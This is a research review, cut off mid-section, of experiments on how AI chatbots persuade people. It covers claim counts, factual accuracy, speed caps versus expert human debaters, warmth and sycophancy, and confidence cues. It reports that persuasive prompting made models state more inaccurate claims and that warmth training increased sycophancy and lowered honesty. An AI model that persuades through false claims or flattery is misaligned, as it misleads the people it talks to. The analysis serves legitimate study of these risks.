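Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used GPT-4o to count the fact-checkable claims in 91,000 conversations, and its counts agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. Prompts that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 percentage points for each extra claim. Claim count accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions.

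The experiment randomized the prompt but not the number of claims, so it shows that telling a model to use facts makes it more persuasive, but not that each extra claim adds 0.30 percentage points. The information prompt may also have made the replies longer or more confident, and the 0.30 estimate includes any effect of those changes. The estimate also comes from comparing only eight prompts, repeated across the experiments. The correlation between claim count and persuasion was 0.77, with a wide 95% interval of 0.09 to 0.99.

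The reward model increased the claim count of the Llama models by 1.15. At 0.30 pp per claim, that should have added about 0.35 pp, but the actual gain was 2.32 pp. Most of the improvement must have come from something other than the number of claims, perhaps better-chosen claims or a more effective manner.

The slope also fits badly with the removal experiments. The average conversation had 5.6 claims and an effect of 9.4 pp. Removing all 5.6 claims at 0.30 pp each would reduce the effect by 1.7 pp, leaving about four-fifths of it, whereas forbidding facts and reasoning removed at least half. The ban may have reduced persuasion more because it also removed reasons that contain nothing to fact-check, or the first few claims may add more than later ones. The conspiracy experiment gives some support to the second explanation. The brief version averaged 18 claims per conversation, the standard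 version 26 and the informing version 33, with no upward trend in persuasion. At 0.30 points per claim, the brief version should have done 2.6 points worse than the standard one. It did an estimated 2.7 points better, with an interval from 1.5 worse to 6.9 better. Conspiracy beliefs may respond differently from opinions on policy, however.

Newer models probably make more claims, so it would be useful to know where the gains level off. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a newer model with the same persuasion prompt made 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 in the experiments of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues. The two studies differed in other ways, so the model may not account for the whole increase.

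### More persuasive and less accurate

Another AI model, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers, rated 81% of the claims in these political conversations as accurate. The proportion was lower where persuasion was higher. With the information prompt, accuracy fell from 78% to 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, and for GPT-4.5 it fell from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points. The researchers also used the model, prompt and training behind each conversation to predict which 500 would be most persuasive. In those conversations, the persuasive effect was 15.9 percentage points and 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

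The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the others. Based on its accuracy rates, people heard about 16 accurate claims and 9 or 10 inaccurate ones with the information prompt, and at most 8 accurate claims and 2 inaccurate ones with the other prompts. Since they heard more of both with the information prompt, either kind could have persuaded them, so these figures don't show that false claims persuade better than true ones.

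Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues think the errors are probably a by-product. They told the larger Llama model to make up information, and it became no more persuasive. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised its share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more informative result is that, across all conditions, the number of inaccurate claims didn't predict persuasion once they controlled for the total number of claims. David Rand, a co-author of this study and of the election experiments, told Science News, in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, that lies are not "more compelling than truth".

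Arguing for the truth seems to help persuaders somewhat when a question has a right answer. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), AI persuaders succeeded 81% of the time when they argued for the true answer and 71% when they argued for a false one. The gap was wide in the first trials (82% versus 60%), when people were very sure of their own answers, and nearly disappeared in the final ones (81% versus 78%), when they were much less sure. Few participants in a ten-minute chat about a topic like housing policy know enough to notice a false statistic, so truth may give a persuader little advantage there.

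Stafford (2025), in *Language models are persuasive*, takes the two large studies as good news for human reason. He argues that language models have no magic words and persuade as people do, by citing evidence and making arguments. If models start spreading falsehoods, he expects people to stop trusting them. The findings support his account of how models persuade better than his prediction about trust. People responded to what looked like evidence, but they seem to have responded about as much when it was wrong. An experiment with one or two short chats can't show whether people would learn to distrust an unreliable model over months of use.

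### What makes an argument good

Stafford's optimism also assumes that the persuasive arguments were good ones, and researchers can measure how good an argument is in at least four ways. For the tuition chat's claim that Texas has seen a net gain, they could ask people how strong it seems, ask a logician how well it would support the policy if it were true, have a fact-checker check whether it is true, or show it to half of a sample and see whether opinions change. These measures can disagree. An invented figure for Texas might seem strong, support the policy and change minds, while a careful study with a wide margin of error might be true and relevant but persuade nobody.

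If a "good" argument is one that has been shown to persuade, then good arguments persuade by definition. Research on the elaboration likelihood model has long had this difficulty. Petty and Cacioppo selected strong arguments by testing them beforehand and keeping those that gave careful readers mostly favourable thoughts. This let them test whether strength matters more when people pay attention, but it doesn't explain what makes an argument strong. The reward model also scored replies by their predicted persuasiveness. Selecting replies by this score made the Llama models more persuasive and slightly less accurate, so the score is no substitute for a measure of truth.

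Ratings of argument strength have a different problem, because people who have just changed their minds have a motive to call the argument good. Costello and colleagues asked participants whose confidence had fallen what they had found persuasive, and asked everyone else why they had not been persuaded. The first group overwhelmingly mentioned facts, evidence and logic. But the question presupposed that something the AI wrote had persuaded them, and it is more respectable to credit the evidence than to say that the AI was nice.

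Logical support and truth don't depend on the audience's reaction, so using them to judge arguments avoids the circularity of defining a good argument as one that persuades. An argument can meet both standards and still mislead, since twenty accurate claims may all come from one side of a dispute. To test whether good arguments persuade, it seems best to have experts judge the claims for accuracy, relevance and balance before anyone measures opinions.

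### The number of arguments as a cue

Counting claims avoids most of these problems, but a count doesn't measure whether anyone weighed the claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted how persuasive both human experts and AI were, and did so better than word count. They give three possible explanations, which they say their data can't distinguish. People may treat the number of claims itself as a cue, each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular person. If the number is a cue, content works like delivery, and a confident tone or an expert's title might have had the same effect.

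The explanation that one argument hits home implies diminishing returns. If each claim independently has a probability p of being the one that matters to the listener, the chance that at least one of n claims does so is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 0.1, the chance is 52% for 7 claims, 85% for 18 and 94% for 26. Cutting a conversation from 26 claims to 18 therefore lowers the chance slightly, while cutting it to 7 lowers it a lot, which is similar to the pattern in the conspiracy experiment. But a cue could produce the same pattern, because 18 claims in three messages may already look impressive. Inaccurate claims also seem to work about as well as accurate ones, but this doesn't tell us which explanation is right. People may be responding to a cue, or they may consider every claim and be unable to tell which are false.

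To separate the three explanations, researchers would have to randomize the claims themselves. They could use experts' judgments of relevance and accuracy to write 16 strong claims and 12 weak ones for each issue, then put them into scripted messages, adding neutral text to keep the messages the same length. Before the chat, each participant would say which consideration matters most to them. The table shows what each explanation predicts, compared with a message with four strong claims.

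| Message | Every claim adds a little | One claim hits home | Number is a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same 4, and a note that 12 more are available | No change | No change | More persuasive |
| The same 4, plus 12 weak claims | Slightly more persuasive | Slightly more persuasive | Much more persuasive |
| 16 strong claims | Much more persuasive | More persuasive | Much more persuasive |
| Only the claim that matters most to the participant | Less persuasive | At least as persuasive | Less persuasive |

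The note about further claims is the most direct test, because it changes how many arguments there seem to be without changing what participants read about the issue. Giving some participants a distracting task would add a second test, because people who can't concentrate should be influenced more by a cue and less by the strength of the claims.

If 12 extra claims are worth 0.30 pp each, the full difference is 3.6 pp. Under the assumptions used earlier, with ratings before and after the chat, an experiment with two groups totalling about 540 people could detect it. But the cue might account for only a third of the difference, or 1.2 pp, and detecting that would take about 4,900 people.

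## Speed and length of messages

Making more claims usually takes more words, and a chatbot can write far faster than a person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues examined whether this speed explains why AI beats skilled human persuaders. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 for the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The experiments produced 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

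### AI against expert persuaders

In three of the experiments, participants discussed one of ten UK policy proposals by text with an AI or a person, without being told which, and rated the proposal before and after. The six AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were all prompted to lead with information, the strategy that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found most persuasive.

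The least skilled human persuaders were a representative sample of online survey workers, who earned £12 an hour. Another group were the top performers among 1,154 such workers in a four-round persuasion tournament. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They voted on which policies everyone would discuss and did about eight hours of paid research each. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, and earned £140 an hour. The best performers in every group except the ordinary survey workers won prizes of up to £1,000. Debaters and persuasion tournament winners also earned roughly £8 per conversation, depending on how their effect compared with the AI's.

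| Human persuaders | Number | Persuasive effect (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

In 71% of their conversations, the human persuaders reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-led ones, but the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison isn't randomized.

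Before the second experiment, 43 of the debaters spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. It let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its prompt, see how much each of their conversations had changed the listener's view, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards their messages were 19% longer and they made 54% more claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp to 9.7 pp, but the researchers couldn't distinguish this increase from zero. Compared only with AI conversations in the same experiment, the debaters trailed by 6.0 pp before coaching and 4.1 pp after it. The highest individual estimate for any human was 9.9 pp, for a coached debater, which was 4.0 pp below the AI's average.

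### The throughput cap

The second experiment also included an AI limited to about human speed and message length. The uncapped AI averaged 294 words per reply and took less than a second. Debaters in the first experiment had averaged 54 words and taken about 95 seconds. For the capped AI, the software drew a delay for each reply from a distribution centred on about 92 seconds, and the AI was prompted to write messages of about 51 words.

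The models followed the length instruction only loosely, so the researchers adjusted it every day. If E is the length they wanted, M the average so far and p the share of conversations already collected, they asked for

ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

words the next day. If replies had averaged 59 words halfway through, for example, the prompt would then ask for 43, to bring the final average down to 51. This matches the average length but not the length of each message, so some replies were longer than a typical debater's and others shorter. The capped AI ended up with an average of 55 words and 92 seconds.

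The cap reduced the AI's lead over the coached debaters from 4.1 pp to 0.0 pp (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). The capped AI was 4.2 pp less persuasive than the uncapped one. Since the researchers randomly assigned people to the two versions, this difference is good evidence that something about throughput affects persuasion, though it is harder to tell what.

### Did the lost claims make the difference?

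Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues think the AI won because it could fit more claims into a conversation. The cap reduced the average from about 37 claims to about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect, and the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Thirteen averages are too few to show much about accuracy, but listeners' judgments suggest that they rarely noticed errors. The share of a partner's claims that were false correlated at only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner had "lied or made things up".

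Listeners also rated their partner lower under the cap. On 0–100 scales, ratings of argument strength and of how much people had learned each fell by about 11.8 points, while feeling understood fell by 6.8 and enjoyment by 6.4. The researchers conclude that the cap mainly affected information, not warmth or rapport. That seems too strong, because the drop in feeling understood was more than half as large as the drop in argument strength. People also gave these ratings after the conversation, so those whom the AI had persuaded less may have rated everything about it a little lower. The researchers raise a similar worry about the ratings in their donation experiment.

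The claim counts are a bigger problem for this explanation. Suppose the lost claims caused the entire 4.2-point drop. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, so each doubling would add about 2.6 points. The debaters' 54% increase was about 1.6 claims, from roughly 3 per conversation to between 4 and 5. At 2.6 points per doubling, they should have gained about 1.6 points, which is compatible with the 1.0 they gained. But the capped AI, with 12 claims, should then have beaten the coached debaters by about 3.6 points, and it only tied with them.

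So the debaters persuaded more per claim than the capped AI did. The researchers' regression weakly supports this. When it includes the capped AI, human persuaders do 1.4 points better than AI making the same number of claims (interval −0.1 to 3.0). When it excludes the capped AI, they do 0.9 points worse (−3.0 to 1.1). Both intervals include zero, the first only just. The long waits may have hurt the AI, or perhaps a model told to lead with information writes poorly when limited to 50 words. The debaters may also have chosen their few claims well.

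### What delay and length do on their own

The cap changed the length of replies, the delay and the number of claims together. It also raised ratings of the partner's human-likeness by 7.5 points. This fits earlier studies, cited in *Beyond Words* (2025), in which people found chatbots more human-like when their replies took longer, though those people knew they were talking to a bot.

Some evidence isolates the effect of delay, but on the perceived quality of answers, not on persuasion. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, had 240 people use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. The first word of each reply appeared after 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the rest appeared at the same speed for everyone. People who waited 2 seconds rated the replies 5.76 out of 7 for thoughtfulness, compared with 6.09 and 6.11 for those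 who waited longer. Trust in the information didn't differ detectably.

An instant answer can also look worse than the same answer appearing gradually. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Worth the Wait?*, studied a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. To save money, the site sometimes replayed a stored answer, typically in 0.3 seconds, instead of generating a new one that visitors could watch appear. The researchers found 265 texts that had received votes in both forms. Leaving out ties, the same text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared at once. Visitors were also more likely to call the instant version superficial or incorrect. Among answers that appeared gradually, slower ones were no more likely to win, but they did make visitors less likely to ask another question.

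If these findings carry over to persuasion, near-instant replies made the uncapped AI less persuasive. Slowing it down would then have helped, so the loss of words and claims must have reduced its effect by more than 4.2 points. But 92 seconds is over four times the longest delay that Tan and colleagues tested. A wait that long may bore people or give them time to think of objections, so it is uncertain whether the delay helped or hurt.

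Length can persuade without adding any arguments, at least for some people. Wood, Kallgren and Preisler (1985), in *Access to Attitude-Relevant Information in Memory as a Determinant of Persuasion*, gave 120 students an interview transcript that argued against protecting the environment. Each version had three arguments, either strong or weak, and each argument ran to about 160 words or about half that. The long and short versions contained essentially the same information. In an earlier session, the students had listed what they knew about the subject and what they had done about it. Among those who listed least, the long versions moved opinions about 1.5 points further on a 15-point scale. Among the others, length made no detectable difference, but argument strength mattered to those who had listed most.

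These groups were small, with 8 to 14 students reading each version, and a direct test of whether length mattered more to the less informed students wasn't significant. Forty years later, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found a compatible pattern, with AI leading human persuaders by 7.0 pp among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 pp among those who knew more. Less informed people may have treated the long replies as a sign of a strong case, or they may have had more to learn from them. Claim count predicts persuasion better than word count, which suggests that length isn't the main cause, but the two counts tend to rise together, and nobody varied them separately.

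*Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025) varied the maximum length of persuasive messages. Longer messages persuaded more, with signs of diminishing returns, but the listeners were AI models, which don't get tired of reading as people do.

### Experiments that would separate them

A better experiment would add versions of the AI between the capped and uncapped ones. The four versions in the middle of this table are new, and their figures are targets.

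| Version | Words per reply | Delay | Claims per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncapped | 294 | Under 1 s | 37 |
| Long but slow | 294 | 92 s | 37 |
| Short but instant | 55 | Under 1 s | 12 |
| Same claims in fewer words | 150 | Under 1 s | 37 |
| Same length, fewer claims | 294 | Under 1 s | 12 |
| Capped | 55 | 92 s | 12 |

The long but slow version differs from the uncapped AI only in delay. If it persuades as well, the wait didn't matter, at least for long replies. Comparing the short but instant version with the capped AI would show whether the wait matters for short replies. The version with the same claims in fewer words would show how much the extra words add to persuasion. It needs about 150 words per reply because, over seven replies, 55 words would leave only about ten for each claim. The version with fewer claims would fill the space by explaining each claim at greater length,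 much as Wood and colleagues did, and would show how much the other 25 claims add to persuasion.

The researchers would have to fix the number of replies in every version. Seven waits of 92 seconds add almost eleven minutes to a conversation, and if people in the slow versions left early, they would also see fewer claims. Under the assumptions used earlier, detecting a 2-point difference between any two versions would require about 880 conversations in each, or 5,300 in all. This would be feasible, since Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues collected 6,489 conversations with the uncapped AI in their first two experiments.

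Researchers could also help the human persuaders send messages faster. The chat software stopped everyone from pasting text, to keep out AI-written messages, and human persuaders couldn't type while they waited for a reply. Debaters who had researched the issues for hours therefore had to compose every message from scratch. Letting them paste paragraphs they had written beforehand would show how much of AI's lead depended on these rules.

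### Donations

In the fourth experiment, participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence. More people gave something after talking to the AI, but most of its advantage came from larger gifts.

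This experiment had no capped AI, so it can't show whether throughput matters for donations. The researchers had also told the AI to use concrete facts about what a single donation achieves, because earlier work had found that packing a conversation with information, the best approach for changing opinions, does less to make people act. Part of the AI's success may therefore be due to the researchers' choice of strategy. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that decisions about fractions of a pound may reveal little about real donations. This is fair, especially since the participants had only just received the money.

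### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues recontacted their participants, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the policies again. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 pp immediately after the chat to 1.9 pp (interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 pp to 0.4 pp. The AI's lead was now 1.5 pp, about a quarter of its original size. The researchers hadn't preregistered this follow-up, but people who had talked to an AI were about as likely to return as those who had talked to a human.

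Participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much of it participants gave away.

The remaining effect on opinions makes it less likely that people had merely told the researchers what they wanted to hear. Comparing the capped and uncapped AI at follow-up would be a better test of whether the AI's speed kept people from thinking its arguments through than comparing AI with humans, because the same models wrote the capped and uncapped messages. If speed worked by leaving people no time to object, the uncapped AI's extra 4.2 points should fade faster than the rest of its effect.

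## Warmth, praise and empathy

Participants felt less understood by the slowed-down AI than by the fast one, so the throughput cap may have removed some warmth along with the claims. Warmth and claims are hard to separate because language models tend to be warm without being told to be. Dönmez and Falenska (2025), in *I understand your perspective*, had three older models answer posts from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. Nearly every reply contained an expression of trust, often the phrase in the paper's title. Such expressions were among the rarest features of the human comments that had changed a poster's mind. Online workers judged the model's reply more likely than the human one to change the poster's view in 83% of cases, but the study didn't measure whether views changed, and the replies differed in argument as well as tone.

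### The same arguments in a warmer tone

*Personalized to Persuade* is the cleanest test of warmth so far because its assistant used the same pre-written arguments in every condition. The 407 British participants read about Harborview, an invented city planning an automatic flood barrier. Experts had assessed the project's risks and recommended setting aside money to cover them, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget and rated their confidence in the experts' assessment from 0 to 100. They then asked questions of an assistant based on GPT-5.4, which argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Afterwards they repeated the decision and the rating, and the drop in their confidence was the measure of persuasion.

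Every answer had a sentence answering the question, three bullet points explaining it, and a closing sentence inviting the participant to reconsider the budget. The warm version added emojis and one of three greetings that praised the question, such as "Great question". The second factor was personal context. For example, the assistant might tell a nurse that it would explain the point based on their background in nursing, then use analogies from a hospital ward. Crossing the two factors gave four groups of 100 to 103 people.

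Participants rated how warm, friendly, kind and enthusiastic the answers were. This was a manipulation check, a test of whether they noticed the difference the researchers meant to create. The warm assistants averaged 5.41 out of 7 and the neutral ones 4.49. Participants did notice the difference, but it was less than a point, and even the neutral assistants scored above the midpoint of the scale.

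This table shows how many points of confidence in the experts each group lost.

| | No personal context | Personal context |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral tone | 11.5 | 4.4 |
| Warm tone | 4.0 | 8.2 |

The neutral assistant without personal context persuaded people most, producing a drop of 11.5. Adding warmth or personal context alone reduced the drop by more than half. Adding both reduced it only to 8.2, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from 11.5.

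Their main statistical model, which also takes account of participants' personality, experience with AI and trust in the assistant, gives similar figures. Let w be 1 for a warm tone and c be 1 for personal context, and let each be 0 otherwise. Compared with the neutral assistant without context, the drop in confidence changes by

−7.16w − 7.06c + 11.25wc

Without personal context, warmth makes the assistant 7.16 points less persuasive. With personal context, the effect of warmth is 11.25 points higher, which makes the assistant 4.09 points more persuasive, though the 4.09-point gain could be due to chance. The average of the two effects is about −1.5 points; the researchers estimate it at −1.9, with an interval from −6.5 to 2.8. This average shows no detectable effect of warmth, but it is a poor guide to any particular chatbot, since some products remember details about their users and others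 know nothing about them.

These estimates may well be too large. With about 100 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a 9.5-point effect of warmth alone or a 13-point interaction. The measured values were smaller but still reached significance, and in a study of this size, estimates that only just reach significance tend to exaggerate the true effect. Detecting an interaction half as large would take about 2,300 people. Every group also heard arguments, so the experiment compares the assistants with one another but doesn't measure the full effect of any of them.

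Participants' decisions didn't differ detectably between the groups. Among those who had first approved the budget, between 54% and 60% rejected it after the chat, depending on the group, while 9.5% of those who had first rejected it switched to approval. But the comparison between the warm and neutral assistants without personal context included only about 70 people per group who had first approved the budget. The margin of error was therefore about 16 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a fairly large effect of warmth on decisions.

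It isn't clear why warmth made the assistant less persuasive. The compliments may have made people suspect that it wanted something from them. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, telling people that a chatbot meant to persuade them reduced its effect by 6.8 points, so suspicion could plausibly have an effect of this size, but nobody asked the flood-barrier participants whether they were suspicious. The emojis may also have made the assistant look less competent on a serious subject. The researchers suggest that references to someone's background fit a friendly assistant but seem odd from a detached one, which might explain the interaction.

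Length probably doesn't explain the effect of warmth, because the warm answers weren't longer than the neutral ones. Personal context added about 21 words per answer in both tones, so length can't explain the interaction either. Warmth and personal context both made the answers easier to read. When the researchers adjusted for readability, warmth alone no longer had a significant effect, but the adjustment may remove part of warmth's own effect.

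Greetings and emojis are also a limited form of warmth. The assistant didn't respond to anyone's feelings, and people had little reason to have feelings about an invented flood barrier. There were only three greetings, so anyone who asked four questions would have seen at least one of them twice. A friend who listens to a worry and then disagrees might have a different effect. Costello and colleagues instead made a chatbot much less friendly and detected no drop in how persuasive its case against conspiracy theories was.

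Warmth may help more when people are unsure and have only the chatbot to go on. In *The Decision to Verify*, the same three researchers (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) gave 199 people six hard multiple-choice questions, such as which animals other than primates first recognized themselves in a mirror. A warm or neutral chatbot displayed an answer to each question, and three of its six answers, chosen at random, were wrong. Although participants could check the answers online, those with the warm chatbot agreed with its wrong answers more often. Unlike the flood-barrier participants, they hadn't just read an expert opinion on the other side. But accepting a trivia answer is different from giving up a view one already holds.

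### When warmth changes the answers

The template in *Personalized to Persuade* prevented the warm assistant from using different arguments. Most chatbots have no such template, and making the model itself warmer may change what it claims.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging in size from a version of Llama to GPT-4o. They had GPT-4o rewrite each ChatGPT reply in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style without changing its meaning. They then trained the five models on the rewritten replies and asked the original and warm versions the same questions about trivia, common misconceptions, medicine and conspiracy theories.

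The warm versions gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the original versions on average, with increases from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medicine. The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who is feeling down thinks the Earth is flat, and the warm model sympathizes and agrees. Researchers call this tendency to affirm a user's beliefs, true or false, sycophancy. The warm replies were also shorter, but adjusting for length only reduced the average gap from 7.4 points to 7.0.

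Extra training can damage a model whatever the tone, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold versions' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, depending on the model and the kind of question. The warm versions kept nearly all of their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception in the smallest model, so a developer who ran only those tests would probably miss the problem.

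*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* first reported these results in 2025. In October 2026, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues objected in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* that the warm models should be compared with a model trained on the same conversations with the replies unchanged. They rebuilt the data at about ten times the size, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three small models on either the original or the warm replies. Both papers used questions about trivia, common misconceptions and medicine. Averaged over those three sets, accuracy in the 2026 paper changed by these percentage points.

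| Model | Trained on original replies | Trained on warm replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.3 | −6.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | −5.7 | −6.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −9.0 | −5.3 |

Across the three models, scores fell 6.3 points after training on the original replies and 5.9 points after training on the warm ones. Shi and colleagues attribute the drops to a mismatch between the long, varied conversations used for training and the single factual questions used in the tests. When they trained the same models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests and had only warm replies, scores on these three sets fell by an average of only about half a point.

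So warmth need not reduce factual accuracy much. But the cold models in the first study mostly didn't get worse, as they should have if the conversations themselves had done the damage. That study used larger models and much less data, and concise cold replies may simply be good training for factual questions. The reply's average also depends heavily on DeepSeek-R1. In the other two models, warm training harmed accuracy slightly more than training on the original replies did.

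The reply's results on sycophancy are less informative. In its test, models give their opinions on philosophy, politics and language research after a user has given theirs. Even before extra training, the three models picked the user's answer 94% to 96% of the time, so warmth could not have made them much more sycophantic. The reply also tests whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. After warm training on the examples that resembled the tests, the three models' honesty scores on this test fell by 23, 9 and 13 points. When Shi and colleagues matched the tone to the subject, for example by using a firm tone for correcting users and a warm one only for emotional support, two models lost 8 and 6 points and the third gained 20. Using warmth everywhere does seem to make models worse, though more in honesty than in factual knowledge.

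Persuasion researchers usually instruct a model to be warm and rarely train it to be, and the effects of these instructions are erratic. When Shi and colleagues told models to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend, GPT-4o-mini's score on trivia fell from 73% to 62%, though some of this drop may reflect a scoring method that can mark a correct but chatty answer as wrong. Llama's score rose from 39% to 65% in mathematics but fell from 43% to 22% in medical reasoning. Ibrahim and colleagues also found that instructions had weaker and less consistent effects than training.

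An experimenter who tells a chatbot to be warm has to check the transcripts, especially for sycophancy. A persuader has to disagree with the user, so a warm chatbot that concedes more points makes a weaker case.

### Warmth, competence and trust

Many studies of warm chatbots measure trust instead of opinion change. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) varied warmth and competence separately. In the study, 58 people, most of them young adults, talked to Gemini 2.0 about biology, American history, healthy living or relationships. Each person talked to nine versions, one for each combination of minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence, and rated each version on seven-point scales.

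Raising the chatbot's competence from minimal to maximal increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. The effect of competence didn't detectably depend on the level of warmth, or vice versa. Warmth also raised ratings of how human the chatbot seemed by 1.3 points, but competence had no detectable effect on those ratings.

Another 57 people were given versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Increasing cognitive empathy (recognizing what someone feels) from minimal to medium raised trust by about half a point, but increasing it further did not raise trust any more. Affective empathy (expressing the same feeling) made the chatbot seem more human but had no detectable effect on trust.

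Most of the competence effect came from the step between minimal and medium, and few people use a chatbot that is barely competent. Between medium and maximal, competence added only 0.3 points and warmth had no detectable effect. Competence is also partly a matter of content here, because a chatbot told to be less capable gives worse answers. The results therefore don't show that competence matters four times as much as warmth.

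Praise can even reduce trust, depending on what it accompanies. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2025) had 224 people discuss self-driving cars with a chatbot that either kept to a balanced view or shifted towards theirs, and that either praised them or stayed neutral in tone. Shifting towards people's views made them find the neutral chatbot more authentic and trust it more, but had the opposite effect when the chatbot praised them. Sun and Wang suggest that people accept one pleasing signal but become suspicious of two. *Personalized to Persuade* found an interaction in the other direction, with two cues together doing less harm than their separate effects would predict. However, its second cue was personal context rather than agreement, and it measured persuasion rather than trust.

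A person's trust in a speaker can change without their view of the issue changing, and vice versa. In the experiment on self-driving cars, the neutral chatbot gained trust by adopting people's opinions rather than changing them. In the flood-barrier experiment, warmth reduced persuasion when there was no personal context but had no detectable effect on trust.

Different kinds of trust can also be related to persuasion in opposite ways. In the same experiment, people who rated the assistant as more honest and unbiased moved 3.5 points further from the experts for each additional point on the seven-point trust scale. People who felt more secure and comfortable relying on it moved 2.9 points less for each additional point. Each figure holds the other kind of trust constant. These are correlations, and participants rated their trust after the chat, so changing their minds may have affected how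 much they trusted the assistant. Trust might still lead to persuasion over months if people keep returning to a chatbot they trust, but a rating after one short chat doesn't measure that.

Even opinion change is a poor proxy for behaviour. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found no correlation between the effects of AI conversations on attitudes and their effects on behaviour. An information-led prompt, the kind that is very effective at changing opinions, was the worst at getting people to sign a petition. A warm tone that makes a chatbot worse at changing opinions might therefore still make it better at collecting signatures. The flood-barrier experiment can't rule this out, because its participants only said what they would decide about an imaginary budget.

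## Confidence and hedging

A chatbot's competence affected trust more than its warmth did, but someone who asks about an unfamiliar subject can't judge competence directly and may go by how certain the chatbot sounds. Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for this tendency to take a speaker's certainty as a sign of knowledge.

Treating confidence as a sign of accuracy often works between people. Someone who knows the way to the station usually gives directions with less hesitation than someone who is guessing, and people criticize a speaker who was confident and wrong more than one who hedged. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, suggest that this heuristic helps chatbots beat people who are paid to persuade. They add that the effect can reverse once listeners learn that a confident speaker was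 wrong.

### Wording, probability and accuracy

A chatbot that says Texas has "definitely" gained from lower tuition is using confident wording. If it says the chance is 90%, it is stating a probability, and a well-calibrated speaker is right nine times in ten when giving that figure. Models also have an internal confidence, the probability they assign to one answer over the alternatives, which users normally don't see. All three can differ from accuracy, the share of answers that are right. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which models stated 94% confidence on average, regardless of how good their explanations were.

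*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well a model's explanations convey its internal confidence to readers. Three older models answered quiz questions and explained their answers, and people estimated from each explanation how likely the answer was to be right. Between a right answer and a wrong one, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' estimates were higher for the right one only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

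In a second experiment, with 179 people, the explanations opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Readers' estimates rose with each increase in stated confidence. Longer explanations also raised their estimates, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Claude against paid persuaders

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 people, of whom 888 took a quiz and 354 acted as persuaders. Each quiz had ten questions with two possible answers, covering trivia, illusions and forecasts. Quiz takers worked alone or while chatting with a partner, either a human persuader or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without knowing which. For each question, the partner was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

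This table shows how often quiz takers gave the answer that the persuader wanted.

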